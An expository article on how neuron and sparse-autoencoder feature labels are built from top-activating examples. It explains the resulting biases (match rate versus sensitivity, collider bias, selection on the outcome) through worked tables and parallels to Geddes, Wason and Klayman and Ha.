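# How looking only at activating inputs shapes the labels given to neurons and features

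## Units, activations and how labels are made

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers are set by training, so nobody decides in advance what each part should do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by studying the network's internals. Much of this work starts by picking one small part of the network, looking at the inputs that make it respond, and describing in a few words what those inputs have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples of such labels.

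A person or language model writing a label usually reads only the inputs that produce the strongest response. This selected sample contains no inputs on which the neuron or feature was inactive and few on which it responded weakly, and the sample can miss a whole kind of input. A label based on it can look right but be too broad, too narrow or incomplete.

### Neurons and their activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (often "MLP", for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. The neurons sit in the middle of the feed-forward part. In the simplest design a neuron multiplies every number in the vector z by a weight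 of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

activation = max(0, w · z + b)

Training fixes the weights w and the constant b. The neuron multiplies its activation by a second fixed vector and adds the result to what the later layers receive. So an activation of zero adds nothing, and an activation of 8 adds four times as much as an activation of 2.

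Many recent models use a gated neuron, which multiplies two weighted sums together after passing one of them through a smooth curve. Its activation can be negative. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, still define a neuron as a feed-forward unit whose output is a single number, but they have to consider both its positive and negative extremes. A strongly negative activation subtracts the neuron's vector instead of adding it, so it differs from no response and can have a meaning of its own.

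A unit is anything in a network that produces one number per input, and its activation is that number. The unit is active on an input when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, and silent otherwise. Feldhus and Kopf set the threshold at zero. This works badly for a gated neuron because its smooth activation function almost never outputs exactly zero. How often such a neuron counts as silent therefore depends a lot on the threshold the researcher chooses.

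A unit has an activation at every token, so a text of 60 tokens has 60 activations. Researchers usually describe the whole text by its highest activation. The table below shows this for an invented unit whose activation is never negative and whose threshold is zero.

| Text | Highest activation |
|---|---|
| Lava poured from the volcano's eastern vent. | 9.4 |
| Ash from the erupting volcano closed the airport. | 8.9 |
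| The volcano erupted again before dawn. | 8.3 |
| Villagers fled as the volcano threw out rock. | 7.8 |
| Bake the lava cake until the edges set. | 4.1 |
| A geyser shot boiling water over the path. | 2.2 |
| Steam burst from the cracked boiler. | 1.3 |
| The volcano has been extinct for two million years. | 0.0 |
| We hiked round the rim of a dormant volcano. | 0.0 |
| The committee will meet again on Tuesday. | 0.0 |

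### Sparse autoencoder features

People also label units other than neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of input that seem unrelated, which led much of the field to adopt a substitute. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the original network's activations as a sum of a few components from a long list. These components are the SAE's features.

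An SAE works in two stages. Its encoder takes a vector x of activations from the model and computes one number, f(x), for each feature, with much the same formula as the simple neuron above. Its decoder multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed direction d belonging to that feature and adds everything up, so that

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes training an SAE to minimise the squared gap between x and its reconstruction, plus a constant α times the sum of all the feature activations. The penalty on the sum drives most features to zero on any given input. A larger α leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. With no penalty, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything.

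Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical SAE size of 16,384 to 262,144 features, with under 1% of them above zero on any one input.

An SAE feature can be labelled in the same way as a neuron because both give one number per token, and the invented unit in the table could be either. Features have had most of the attention, and Shone and Dunlap observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that few current interpretability tools work on neurons. Whether features were needed as a substitute for neurons is again in dispute, since Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers can study neurons directly. The dispute has not changed how people find out what a unit responds to. When Shone and Dunlap select neurons for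 safety work in the second part of their study, they still start from automated descriptions and the passages that activate each neuron most.

### From activations to a label

Labelling begins with a large body of text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran their models over 10 million tokens. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, because they were studying a chat model and wanted to capture its behaviour on both kinds of text. The choice of text matters because a unit that responds only to Portuguese tax law will look dead in a collection that has none.

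While the text goes through the model, a program records each unit's activations and sorts the inputs by them. A unit's top examples are the inputs in the dataset with the highest activations. Choi and colleagues define them by taking the highest activation within each excerpt, ranking the excerpts by it, and keeping the first m. For gated neurons they do this twice, once for the most positive activations and once for the most negative. With m set to 4, the top examples of the invented unit are the four sentences about eruptions.

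Raw excerpts are awkward to read, so most pipelines trim and mark them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, removes duplicates, keeps at most 12 examples per feature, and cuts each one to a window of up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak. It then marks the peak token and every stretch of text where the activation is at least 60% of the peak. The marks make the pattern easier to spot, but a token at 30% of the peak looks the same as a token at zero, so some weak activations are invisible even in the top examples.

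Next, a person or model called the explainer writes the label, a short description of what the unit responds to. Choi and colleagues give their explainer between 10 and 20 top examples at a time. In an illustration from Feldhus and Kopf, the explainer gets three snippets, about childhood memories, a deep appreciation of science and the rewards of a career, and answers "Personal experiences or opinions". The examples may share something other than a topic. Kim and colleagues contrast a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" with one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", where the label has to be about spelling. Given the four eruption sentences, an explainer might well write "volcanoes".

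The label then goes to a scorer, the person or model that tests it. The scorer reads the label and some new texts, without seeing their activations, and predicts which texts will activate the unit, or how strongly. A program then computes a score for how well the predictions match the true activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement, with one language model as explainer and another as scorer, as the basis of most current evaluations of SAE features. Given the label "volcanoes", a scorer would correctly predict that the invented unit is active on a new report of an eruption and inactive on the minutes of a committee.

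Pipelines differ in which examples they show the explainer, and this choice affects what the explainer can learn. Paulo and colleagues show it 40 examples from across the feature's activation range, not just the top. The examples therefore include weak activations, but the feature is still active on all 40 texts.

Researchers who study image models work in much the same way. To learn what a unit is sensitive to, they typically focus on images that activate it strongly, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel note in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). These may be photographs from the dataset or synthetic images, which a program makes by starting from some image and adjusting its pixels step by step to raise the activation.

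### Why researchers read the top examples

One reason is the number of units. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small open model that Choi and colleagues labelled, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons. A person who spent one minute on each would need close to four years of full-time work, and a minute is not long for reading a page of disconnected snippets. Because of this scale, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Automation has made labelling affordable. Choi and colleagues put their cost at about 4.6 cents per neuron, and Paulo and colleagues estimate 200 dollars for a million SAE features. But every extra example makes the explainer's prompt longer, which is still a reason to keep the sample small.

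Another is that most units, especially SAE features, are inactive most of the time. Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features, lists one labelled "references to neurons in brain-related contexts" that is active on 0.033% of tokens. For the features Paulo and colleagues studied, activating contexts made up less than 0.01% of the total. An explainer reading random texts would need to read about 10,000, on average, to find one that activated such a feature. Some selection is therefore unavoidable, since nearly all of those texts would be like the committee sentence and rule out almost nothing.

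Top examples also take very little computation to collect. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* describes a run of 4 million stretches of text through Llama-3-8B that kept the top 32 for every neuron and took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. The program only had to store a running list of each neuron's top examples and their positions in the dataset, rather than all the activations. Sampling fairly across a unit's whole range takes more bookkeeping, because the program has to find the range before dividing it up.

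The results are often persuasive, because a unit's top examples frequently share a theme that a reader can spot in seconds. Choi and colleagues justify using top examples by saying that earlier work had often found them useful. A unit's contribution to later layers also grows in proportion to its activation, so the eruption at 9.4 counts for about seven times as much as the boiler at 1.3, if everything else is equal. It is therefore reasonable for someone who has time to read only a few texts to start with the ones where the unit contributes most.

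### What the top examples leave out

The label "volcanoes" fits all four top examples of the invented unit. It is less accurate on the other six texts, and the errors are of different kinds.

The unit has an activation of zero on the sentences about the extinct and dormant volcanoes, so the label is too broad. "Erupting volcanoes" would be better, and a careful explainer might have chosen it, but every volcano in the four top examples is erupting, so they fit both labels equally well. Only a text about a volcano that isn't erupting can distinguish the two labels, and a list of top examples will never contain one. Drawing a few random texts is unlikely to help, because very few of them mention volcanoes.

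The weak activations, by contrast, could support a broader label. The geyser scores 2.2 and the boiler 1.3, and in both, as in an eruption, something hot escapes under pressure. The unit may respond to that in general and most strongly to volcanoes, in which case even "volcanoes" is too narrow. But activations this small may instead be a by-product with no effect on what the model writes, and then a label broad enough to include boilers would be worse than one that ignored them. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour they want to explain sometimes depends on activations below the top of the range, and that their descriptions may not cover those cases.

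The sentence about the cake has an activation of 4.1, which is not especially weak, even though nothing in it is erupting. It is a minority response, a kind of input that makes up a small or weak part of what activates the unit. A complete label would have to mention it, but reading further down the list may not reveal it. If a real dataset contained thousands of news reports about eruptions, all with activations above 7, even the top 1,000 examples would include no desserts. The recipes would appear only at activations of about 4.

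These omissions affect the label in different ways, so no single correction would fix them all. Accounting for silent inputs would make this label narrower, including weak activations might make it wider, and including the minority response would add a clause. The central question is how much each omission distorts the labels of real units. The answer depends on facts that an invented table cannot supply: how often a unit stays silent on inputs that fit its label, whether its weak activations affect what the model does, and how many units have a minority response, like the one to lava cake, below their top examples. It also depends on what the label is for. Someone who wants to use the unit to detect any mention of volcanoes needs to know how it responds to dormant ones, while someone who wants to know what the unit contributes when it is most active may lose very little by reading only the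 top examples.

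## What active inputs can and cannot establish

Two fractions measure how well a label describes a unit, and one can be high while the other is close to zero. The match rate is the share of the unit's active inputs that fit the label, or P(label fits | unit active). The sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, or P(unit active | label fits).

The invented volcano unit, labelled "volcanoes", is active on seven of the ten texts, and four of those seven mention a volcano, so the match rate is 4/7, or 57%. Six texts mention a volcano and the unit is active on four of them, so the sensitivity is 4/6, or 67%. Someone who read only the top four examples would put the match rate at 100%, because all four mention a volcano. A proper estimate requires a fair sample of all texts with activations above the threshold. The match rate also depends on the threshold, and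 would be 100% if the threshold were 5 instead of zero.

### Getting from the match rate to the sensitivity

The share of all inputs that are active and also fit the label equals the match rate times P(unit active). It also equals the sensitivity times P(label fits). Setting the two products equal and dividing gives Bayes' rule:

sensitivity = match rate × P(unit active) / P(label fits)

Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 passages, and 20,000 of them fit a unit's label. The unit is active on 1,000 passages, of which 950 fit the label.

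| | Label fits | Label does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Unit silent | 19,050 | 979,950 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The match rate is 950/1,000, or 95%. The sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.0475, or 4.75%. The unit does not activate on 19,050 of the 20,000 passages that the label describes, but a person who read only the 1,000 active passages would think the label nearly perfect.

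Active passages fill in only the top row of the table. The program computed every activation, so it can count how often the unit is active, but P(label fits) depends on the silent passages. The sensitivity would be 95% if only 50 silent passages fitted the label, but about 0.1% if all of them did. The 1,000 active passages would be the same in either case, so they determine the match rate but barely constrain the sensitivity.

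The match rate can't exceed 1, so the sensitivity can't exceed P(unit active) / P(label fits). Here the unit is active on one passage in a thousand and the label fits one in fifty, so the limit is 5%. Reading 1,000 random passages is an easy way to check this. About 20 would fit the label, which is enough to tell a sensitivity near 5% from one near 95%. The check works less well for rare topics, because if the label fitted only one passage in 10,000, a random thousand would usually contain none.

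*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature whose active examples are all harmful requests. Those examples don't show whether the feature is active on harmful requests in general or only on some of them. Low sensitivity, meaning that a unit is often inactive on inputs that fit its label, is also ambiguous. The label may be too broad, as "volcanoes" is for a unit that responds only to eruptions, or the label may be right and the unit may miss many of the inputs it should respond to.

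Tian and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by not using a label. They show a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, ask it to write ten similar ones, and count how many of those activate the feature. This measures something different from a label's sensitivity. A unit that responded reliably to eruptions would score well, because a model shown only texts about eruptions would write more of them. The label "volcanoes" could still have low sensitivity for the same unit if most texts about volcanoes concern dormant ones.

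### Conflicting names

Papers use different names for these two fractions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so the match rate is "recall" and the sensitivity is "precision". *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, treats each SAE unit as a detector for a known feature of the data, so the match rate is "precision" and the sensitivity is "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary and that published definitions conflict.

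| Term used here | Name if the label predicts the unit | Name if the unit detects the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | Recall | Precision |
| Sensitivity | Precision | Recall |

"Specificity" is more confusing because it is used for two different measures. In medical testing, it is the share of healthy people who test negative. The equivalent for a unit is the share of inputs that don't fit the label and leave the unit inactive, out of all inputs that don't fit the label. In the example that is 979,950/980,000, or 99.995%, but nearly any unit that is rarely active would score as high. Some interpretability researchers instead use "specificity" for the match rate, which is 95%. "Sensitivity" also has more than one meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses it for whether a feature stays active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning.

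### Why a match rate needs a baseline

A match rate of 95% on active inputs is impressive only if the label would rarely fit inputs chosen at random. The label "English prose" might fit 99% of a unit's active inputs, but if 98% of the whole collection is English prose, it would fit a random sample almost as well.

Dividing the match rate by P(label fits) makes the comparison exact. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the sensitivity divided by P(unit active), so it is the factor by which the unit's chance of being active rises when the label fits. For "English prose" the factor is 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. If the unit is active on 0.1% of all passages, it is active on 0.101% of those in English prose. At the same 0.1% rate, the label in the table has a factor of 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 and a sensitivity of 4.75%, so a label can be informative even when its sensitivity is low.

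Judging labels only by their match rate favors broad ones. Every input that fits "volcanoes" also fits "geology", so moving from the narrow label to the broad one can never lower the match rate. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their imaginary unit is active on the dogs and the cat. "Pet" and "animal" both have a match rate of 100%, and only the sensitivity separates them, at 100% for "pet" and 50% for "animal". Sensitivity has the opposite weakness, because "dog" also gets 100% although it leaves out the cat. Showing people highly activating inputs and asking whether the label fits them measures only the match rate, yet according to Oikarinen and colleagues this is perhaps the most common way to check a label.

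Relying only on the ratio to the baseline is also unsafe. A label that fitted only ten passages in the million, all of them active, would have a ratio of 1,000, far above 47.5, but would describe only 1% of what activates the unit. Some scores are meant as a compromise. For example, WPMI, which Oikarinen and colleagues list, corrects for how common a label is overall, and the researcher chooses the strength of the correction.

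### Independent causes that look mutually exclusive

Active inputs can also mislead about how two causes of activation relate to each other. Let a unit be active whenever a passage mentions tennis (X) or mortgages (Y). Each topic appears in 1% of passages, and the two are independent, so both appear in 1% of 1%. In a million passages the counts are these:

| Passage mentions | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|
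| Both | 100 | Active |
| Only tennis | 9,900 | Active |
| Only mortgages | 9,900 | Active |
| Neither | 980,100 | Silent |

The unit is active on 19,900 passages, and tennis appears in 10,000 of them, so P(X | active) = 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%. Every passage that mentions mortgages is active, so looking only at active passages leaves the rate of tennis among mortgage passages at 1%. Tennis appears in every active passage without mortgages, because nothing else activates the unit. As a result, the correlation between the two topics is −0.99 among active passages, compared with zero in the full collection.

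Tennis is equally common in passages that mention mortgages and passages that don't. But removing the 980,100 passages that mention neither topic makes it seem that the unit responds to tennis stories that have nothing to do with money.

Statisticians call this collider bias, or Berkson's paradox (Berkson, 1946, *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*). A collider is a variable that two others influence, and here it is the unit's activity. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives an everyday example. Even if ear infections and throat infections are independent, a patient at an ear, nose and throat clinic who has no ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because some problem brought the patient there.

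The bias can run the other way. Suppose the tennis unit has an activation of 5 for either topic alone and 10 for both. A list of its top 100 examples would then consist entirely of passages with both topics, and an explainer might write "loans to tennis clubs". Whether selection pushes two causes apart or together depends on how they combine, as Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) explain in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*. Write s₁₁ for the chance that an input with both causes enters the sample, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the chances with only one, and s₀₀ for the chance with neither. Selection multiplies the odds ratio, a measure of association that is 1 for independent causes, by

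(s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

If the chances of activation are 100% with both causes, 10% with either one alone and 1% with neither, the factor is 1 and selection does not change the association between the causes. Each cause then multiplies the chance of activation by ten, whether or not the other is present. A higher s₀₀ would make the causes look positively related, and a lower one would make them look negatively related. If a unit is silent whenever both causes are absent, s₀₀ is zero, so a sample of all its active inputs will contain a spurious negative association as long as each cause can activate the unit by itself.

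Griffith and colleagues distinguish collider bias from the more familiar problem of an unrepresentative sample, where a finding may be true of the sample but fail elsewhere. Collider bias can make a causal conclusion wrong even about the cases in the sample. Their example is early COVID-19 testing in Britain, simplified so that only health workers and people with severe symptoms could get a test. Among people who tested positive, health workers would appear to have milder disease than others, even if their work exposed them to more virus and made them sicker on average.

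For the tennis unit, looking only at active passages misleads only about how the topics are related. The label "tennis or mortgages" has a match rate and a sensitivity of 100%, and active passages are a good way to find it.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

The errors above come from the sample, so even a program that counted matches perfectly would make them. They don't require confirmation bias, which is looking for evidence that supports a belief or reading mixed evidence too favorably. An explainer with confirmation bias can make the errors worse, but an impartial one would still lack the inputs that don't activate the neuron or feature.

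Survivorship bias is a closer comparison, since it does concern the sample. It arises when failures drop out of the record, so that a study of old companies, for example, contains none that went bankrupt young. Silent inputs, however, are still in the dataset, and the researcher can run the model on them at any time.

Looking only at activating inputs most closely resembles what political scientists call selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases because they have the outcome that needs explaining. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, points out that someone who studies only fast-growing countries can learn what they have in common, but also needs to know whether slow-growing countries lack it.

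Geddes's main example concerns Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five grew quickly while their governments kept organised labour under control, and many scholars had concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth in East Asia, but only 7% across the wider set of developing countries, where the slope was slightly negative. Repression was very common among fast growers but about as common among slow ones, like a label with a high match rate on a unit's activating inputs and a similar rate on its other inputs.

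Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accept the general warning but doubt some of Geddes's re-tests. One objection is that selecting only high outcomes should normally weaken a correlation. In their example, dropping every case with an outcome below 120, on a scale up to 200, cuts the slope from 0.77 to 0.18. Geddes found a stronger correlation in her fast-growing region, which suggests to them that something other than selection bias caused it. The weakening also affects comparisons between a unit's top examples. If one eruption sentence scores 9.4 and another 7.8, the presence of an eruption can't explain the difference, because both have one. Comparing top examples only with each other therefore hides the cause that separates them from texts that don't activate the unit.

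Collier and Mahoney's other objection is that researchers have to settle which cases they mean to compare before they can call a sample biased. Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats help bring about social revolutions, using Latin American countries, but Skocpol had limited the theory to states without a colonial past. Researchers likewise have to settle which inputs a label is meant to distinguish before they can judge it. "Volcanoes" explains fairly well why the invented unit is active on an eruption and inactive on a committee meeting, but it can't explain why the unit is inactive on a dormant volcano.

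The revolutions also show why one rate is not enough. Geddes counted eight serious military defeats in the countries she examined, only one of which led to a revolution within 20 years, and she took this as a reason to doubt Skocpol's argument. *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) argues that her data support Skocpol if the claim is that threats make revolution more likely, though it agrees that Skocpol hadn't supplied the figures needed for the comparison. One in eight is low, but it has to be compared with the rate of revolution without a defeat, just as a sensitivity of 4.75% has to be compared with a baseline of 0.1%.

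Geddes thinks studies of selected cases are a good source of hypotheses but a poor way to test them, and the same seems true of top-activating examples. Interpretability researchers can test their hypotheses much more easily than she could. Geddes had to build a labour-repression score from government reports, whereas anyone with the model can collect a thousand more non-activating inputs in minutes.

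### When the selection does no harm

Sometimes active inputs are all a person needs. Suppose a company uses a unit as an alarm, and staff read every text that triggers it. The company can estimate how much of that reading will be wasted from the match rate in a fair sample of texts above the alarm's threshold. It needs to look at texts that don't trigger the alarm only if it wants to know what the alarm missed.

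Active inputs can also refute a claim about what a unit requires. One activation on a lava cake recipe shows that the unit does not need a volcano. Some methodologists have argued on similar grounds that tests for a necessary cause should examine cases with the outcome. Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, argues instead that every case in a well-defined population is informative and that sampling from all of them is more efficient. The baseline problem is one reason to be careful. In the earlier example, "English prose" fits 99% of the active inputs, so it is very nearly necessary for the unit's activity, but this reveals almost nothing about the unit because 98% of all inputs are English prose.

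Selecting only activating inputs also does no harm if P(label fits) can be found some other way. For a label like "the word *volcano*", a text search over the dataset gives the count in seconds, and Bayes' rule then gives the sensitivity without anyone reading passages that don't activate the feature. This doesn't work for labels such as "sarcasm", which a text search can't reliably detect.

Otherwise the researcher needs silent inputs for comparison, and it matters how they are chosen and counted. Medical case-control studies recruit people who have a disease, and *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* notes that they depend on a comparison group whose exposures are typical of the general population. For a unit, the equivalent is a random sample of silent inputs. Hard negatives, which are silent inputs picked because they resemble active ones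 or fit the label, help narrow a label, but they would make inputs that fit the label look far more common among silent inputs than they are.

The sample must also be weighted to match the collection. If a researcher took the 1,000 active passages from the first example and 1,000 random silent ones, about 19 of the silent passages would fit the label. Pooling the two groups without weights would give a sensitivity of 950/969, or 98%. But each silent passage in the sample represents 999 in the collection, so the 19 represent about 19,000, and weighting them accordingly brings the estimate back to just under 5%.

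## How people test hypotheses with positive examples

People tend to look at positive examples even when they can choose their own evidence, which an explainer given only active inputs cannot do. Psychologists have argued since 1960 about how much harm this tendency does.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to use as few sets as possible and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

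Only 6 of the 29 students (21%) gave the correct rule on their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, most often "numbers increasing by two", and one never announced a rule. The students who were wrong had tested 3.7 sets on average, compared with 8 for the six who were right. They had also mostly tested sets that agreed with their own ideas. By Wason's count, the successful students' sets conflicted with the reasons they had given nearly twice as often as they agreed, while the others' sets conflicted only about a quarter as often as they agreed.

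One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5, and announced that the rule was to add two each time. After hearing that this was wrong, she tried sets such as 1, 50, 99 and 3, 10, 17, and announced three more rules, all amounting to equal spacing. Every set she had written so far was equally spaced. Then she tried 1, 4, 9, heard that it followed the rule, and immediately gave the right answer.

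The task is hard because every set that increases by two also fits the true rule, which is that the numbers increase. A student who believes the rule is "increasing by two" will hear "yes" to every example of it they test. A "no" may not help either, because a student with that belief would also expect a "no" to 6, 4, 2. Only a "yes" to a set that the student's rule excludes can show that their rule is too narrow.

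Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs in a situation that doesn't look scientific. He also considered gentler explanations, such as students assuming that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6 because they were used to number-series puzzles. Later results suggest that the task itself partly explains why so few students tested their beliefs. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, found that students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with them.

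Participants also did much better after a small change in wording. In a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues, the experimenter called increasing sets "DAX" and all other sets "MED", instead of saying "yes" and "no". Participants tested even fewer sets that they expected not to be DAX, but they treated MED as a second rule and found the boundary between the two by looking for examples of MED.

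### Two kinds of positive test

Psychologists often described Wason's result as confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this confused testing cases you expect to be positive with avoiding cases that might prove you wrong. They called the first the positive test strategy and showed that it can be a good way to find out that you are wrong. Whether it works depends on how the hypothesis overlaps with the truth.

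Suppose the hypothesis is "increasing by two". The table gives five possible true rules, with an example of each kind of error the hypothesis would make.

| True rule | The hypothesis is | Set it wrongly includes | Set it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | None | 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 | None |
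| Decreasing numbers | Entirely wrong | 6, 8, 10 | 9, 5, 1 |
| Increasing by two | Correct | None | None |

The example 2, 4, 6 rules out "decreasing numbers", but a student who guesses "numbers that increase by two" can't tell which of the other four situations applies. If the true rule is "increasing numbers", the student will never find the mistake by testing more sets that increase by two. If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", the student can find the mistake only by testing such sets, because any set that doesn't increase by two breaks both the guess and the true rule.

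People can run a positive test in two ways. They can pick a case that fits the hypothesis and check whether it has the property of interest, which Klayman and Ha call a positive hypothesis test. Or they can pick a case already known to have the property and check whether it fits the hypothesis, which Klayman and Ha call a positive target test. Wason's students could not run the second kind. Meteorologists with a theory about which weather conditions produce tornadoes could run a positive hypothesis test by going to places with those conditions and waiting for a tornado, or a positive target test by looking up the conditions wherever tornadoes have occurred.

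The two tests expose different errors. Waiting where the theory predicts a tornado can show that the conditions are not sufficient, if no tornado comes. Looking up past tornadoes can show that the conditions are not necessary, if some tornadoes formed without them. Each test also has a negative version that exposes the same error as the other positive test. Watching places without the conditions can find a tornado that the theory did not predict, and checking the weather on days without tornadoes can find that the conditions were present but did not produce one.

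Reading a unit's active inputs is a positive target test. An active input that doesn't fit the label shows that the label is too narrow, as the lava cake recipe does for "volcanoes". But active inputs can't show that a label is too broad, because that takes inputs that fit the label but don't activate the unit. Finding such inputs requires a positive hypothesis test, such as collecting texts about volcanoes and running the model on them.

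So an explainer risks settling on a hypothesis that is too broad, whereas Wason's students settled on ones that were too narrow. Most of the students relied mainly on positive hypothesis tests, which can't reveal that a hypothesis is too narrow. If Wason had shown them a random selection of sets that followed his rule, they would have seen something like 1, 18, 23 almost at once and given up on "increasing by two". But examples that follow the rule only protect against this error if they are representative. A student who saw only 8, 10, 12 and 14, 16, 18 would have been just as confident and wrong, and a unit's top examples can be that uniform.

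In Wason's other famous puzzle, the four-card problem, people often run a positive target test that can't disprove the claim. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The claim is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turn over the E and the 4, or only the E. Only the E and the 7 could disprove the claim. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the claim allows consonants to have even numbers too.

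"Every text about a volcano activates this unit" has the same logical form as the rule in the card problem. Only texts about volcanoes and texts that don't activate the unit could disprove it. Reading texts that activate the unit is like turning over the 4, because it can't disprove the claim. Klayman and Ha note that people do much better on the card problem when the content makes the relevant error obvious. When asked to enforce the rule that beer drinkers must be over 19, people check the beer drinkers and those under 19.

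### The argument from rarity

Klayman and Ha defend positive tests mostly with arithmetic. Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, and a theory picks out 10 people as likely patients and is right about 8 of them. The theory names two healthy people and misses two sick ones. Examining someone from the 10 it names, or from the 10 who are sick, gives a 20% chance of finding a mistake, compared with about 0.2% for someone from the 990 it doesn't name or the 990 who are healthy.

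In general, if the property and the hypothesis each cover a share p of all cases, then

error rate among predicted cases = error rate among excluded cases × (1 − p) / p

Whenever p is below one half, a positive hypothesis test is more likely than a negative one to find a counterexample, and when p is 1%, it is 99 times as likely. The same is true of target tests. Someone trying to disprove a theory should therefore usually look at positive cases.

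The argument assumes the property is rare. Klayman and Ha think this is usually the case, partly because people tend to redescribe a common property in terms of its rare opposite. If 80% of a population had a disease, researchers would start asking what made the other 20% immune. The assumption is very safe for most sparse autoencoder features, which are active on a tiny fraction of text. It is less safe for gated neurons, because how often they count as active depends on the researcher's threshold.

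The case for positive testing also assumes that the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the true rule, and this assumption is easier to get wrong than the one about rarity. Wason's task meets the rarity condition, since only about one in six sets of three numbers is in increasing order. Positive tests fail there because "increasing by two" covers far fewer sets than "increasing order". Klayman and Ha argue that people seldom put much trust in a hypothesis that they believe greatly over-predicts or under-predicts, but judging this requires some idea of how many cases the hypothesis covers. Someone who reads only activating inputs never sees how many non-activating inputs also fit the label.

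A label that is much too broad makes the choice of test very important. In the earlier example of a million passages, the unit is active on 1,000 and the label fits 20,000, including 950 of the active ones. The chance that one randomly chosen case contradicts the label is different for each test:

| Passage chosen because | Test | Chance of a counterexample | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label fits | Positive hypothesis test | 19,050 / 20,000 = 95% | Label too broad |
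| The unit is active | Positive target test | 50 / 1,000 = 5% | Label too narrow |
| The unit is silent | Negative target test | 19,050 / 999,000 = 1.9% | Label too broad |
| The label does not fit | Negative hypothesis test | 50 / 980,000 = 0.005% | Label too narrow |

The arithmetic supports Klayman and Ha's preference for positive tests, since each one is far better than the negative test that exposes the same error, but it supports using both positive tests. Someone who ran only the positive target test, which means reading active inputs, would find a few exceptions to the label and miss the main problem. The first passage chosen to fit the label would probably reveal that problem. The rarity argument is therefore a weak defence of reading only active inputs.

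One might also object that finding a counterexample is the wrong goal. Most useful rules have exceptions, so a single failure proves little. Klayman and Ha reply by measuring how much a test should be expected to change a person's belief. For a positive hypothesis test, they get

expected change = 2 × (z − e) × P(the hypothesis is the best available)

where z is the chance that the prediction fails and e is the failure rate that even the best possible rule would have. The same formula holds for negative tests, with their own values of z and e. If the unavoidable error is similar for both, the advice stays the same: choose the test with the higher chance of failure.

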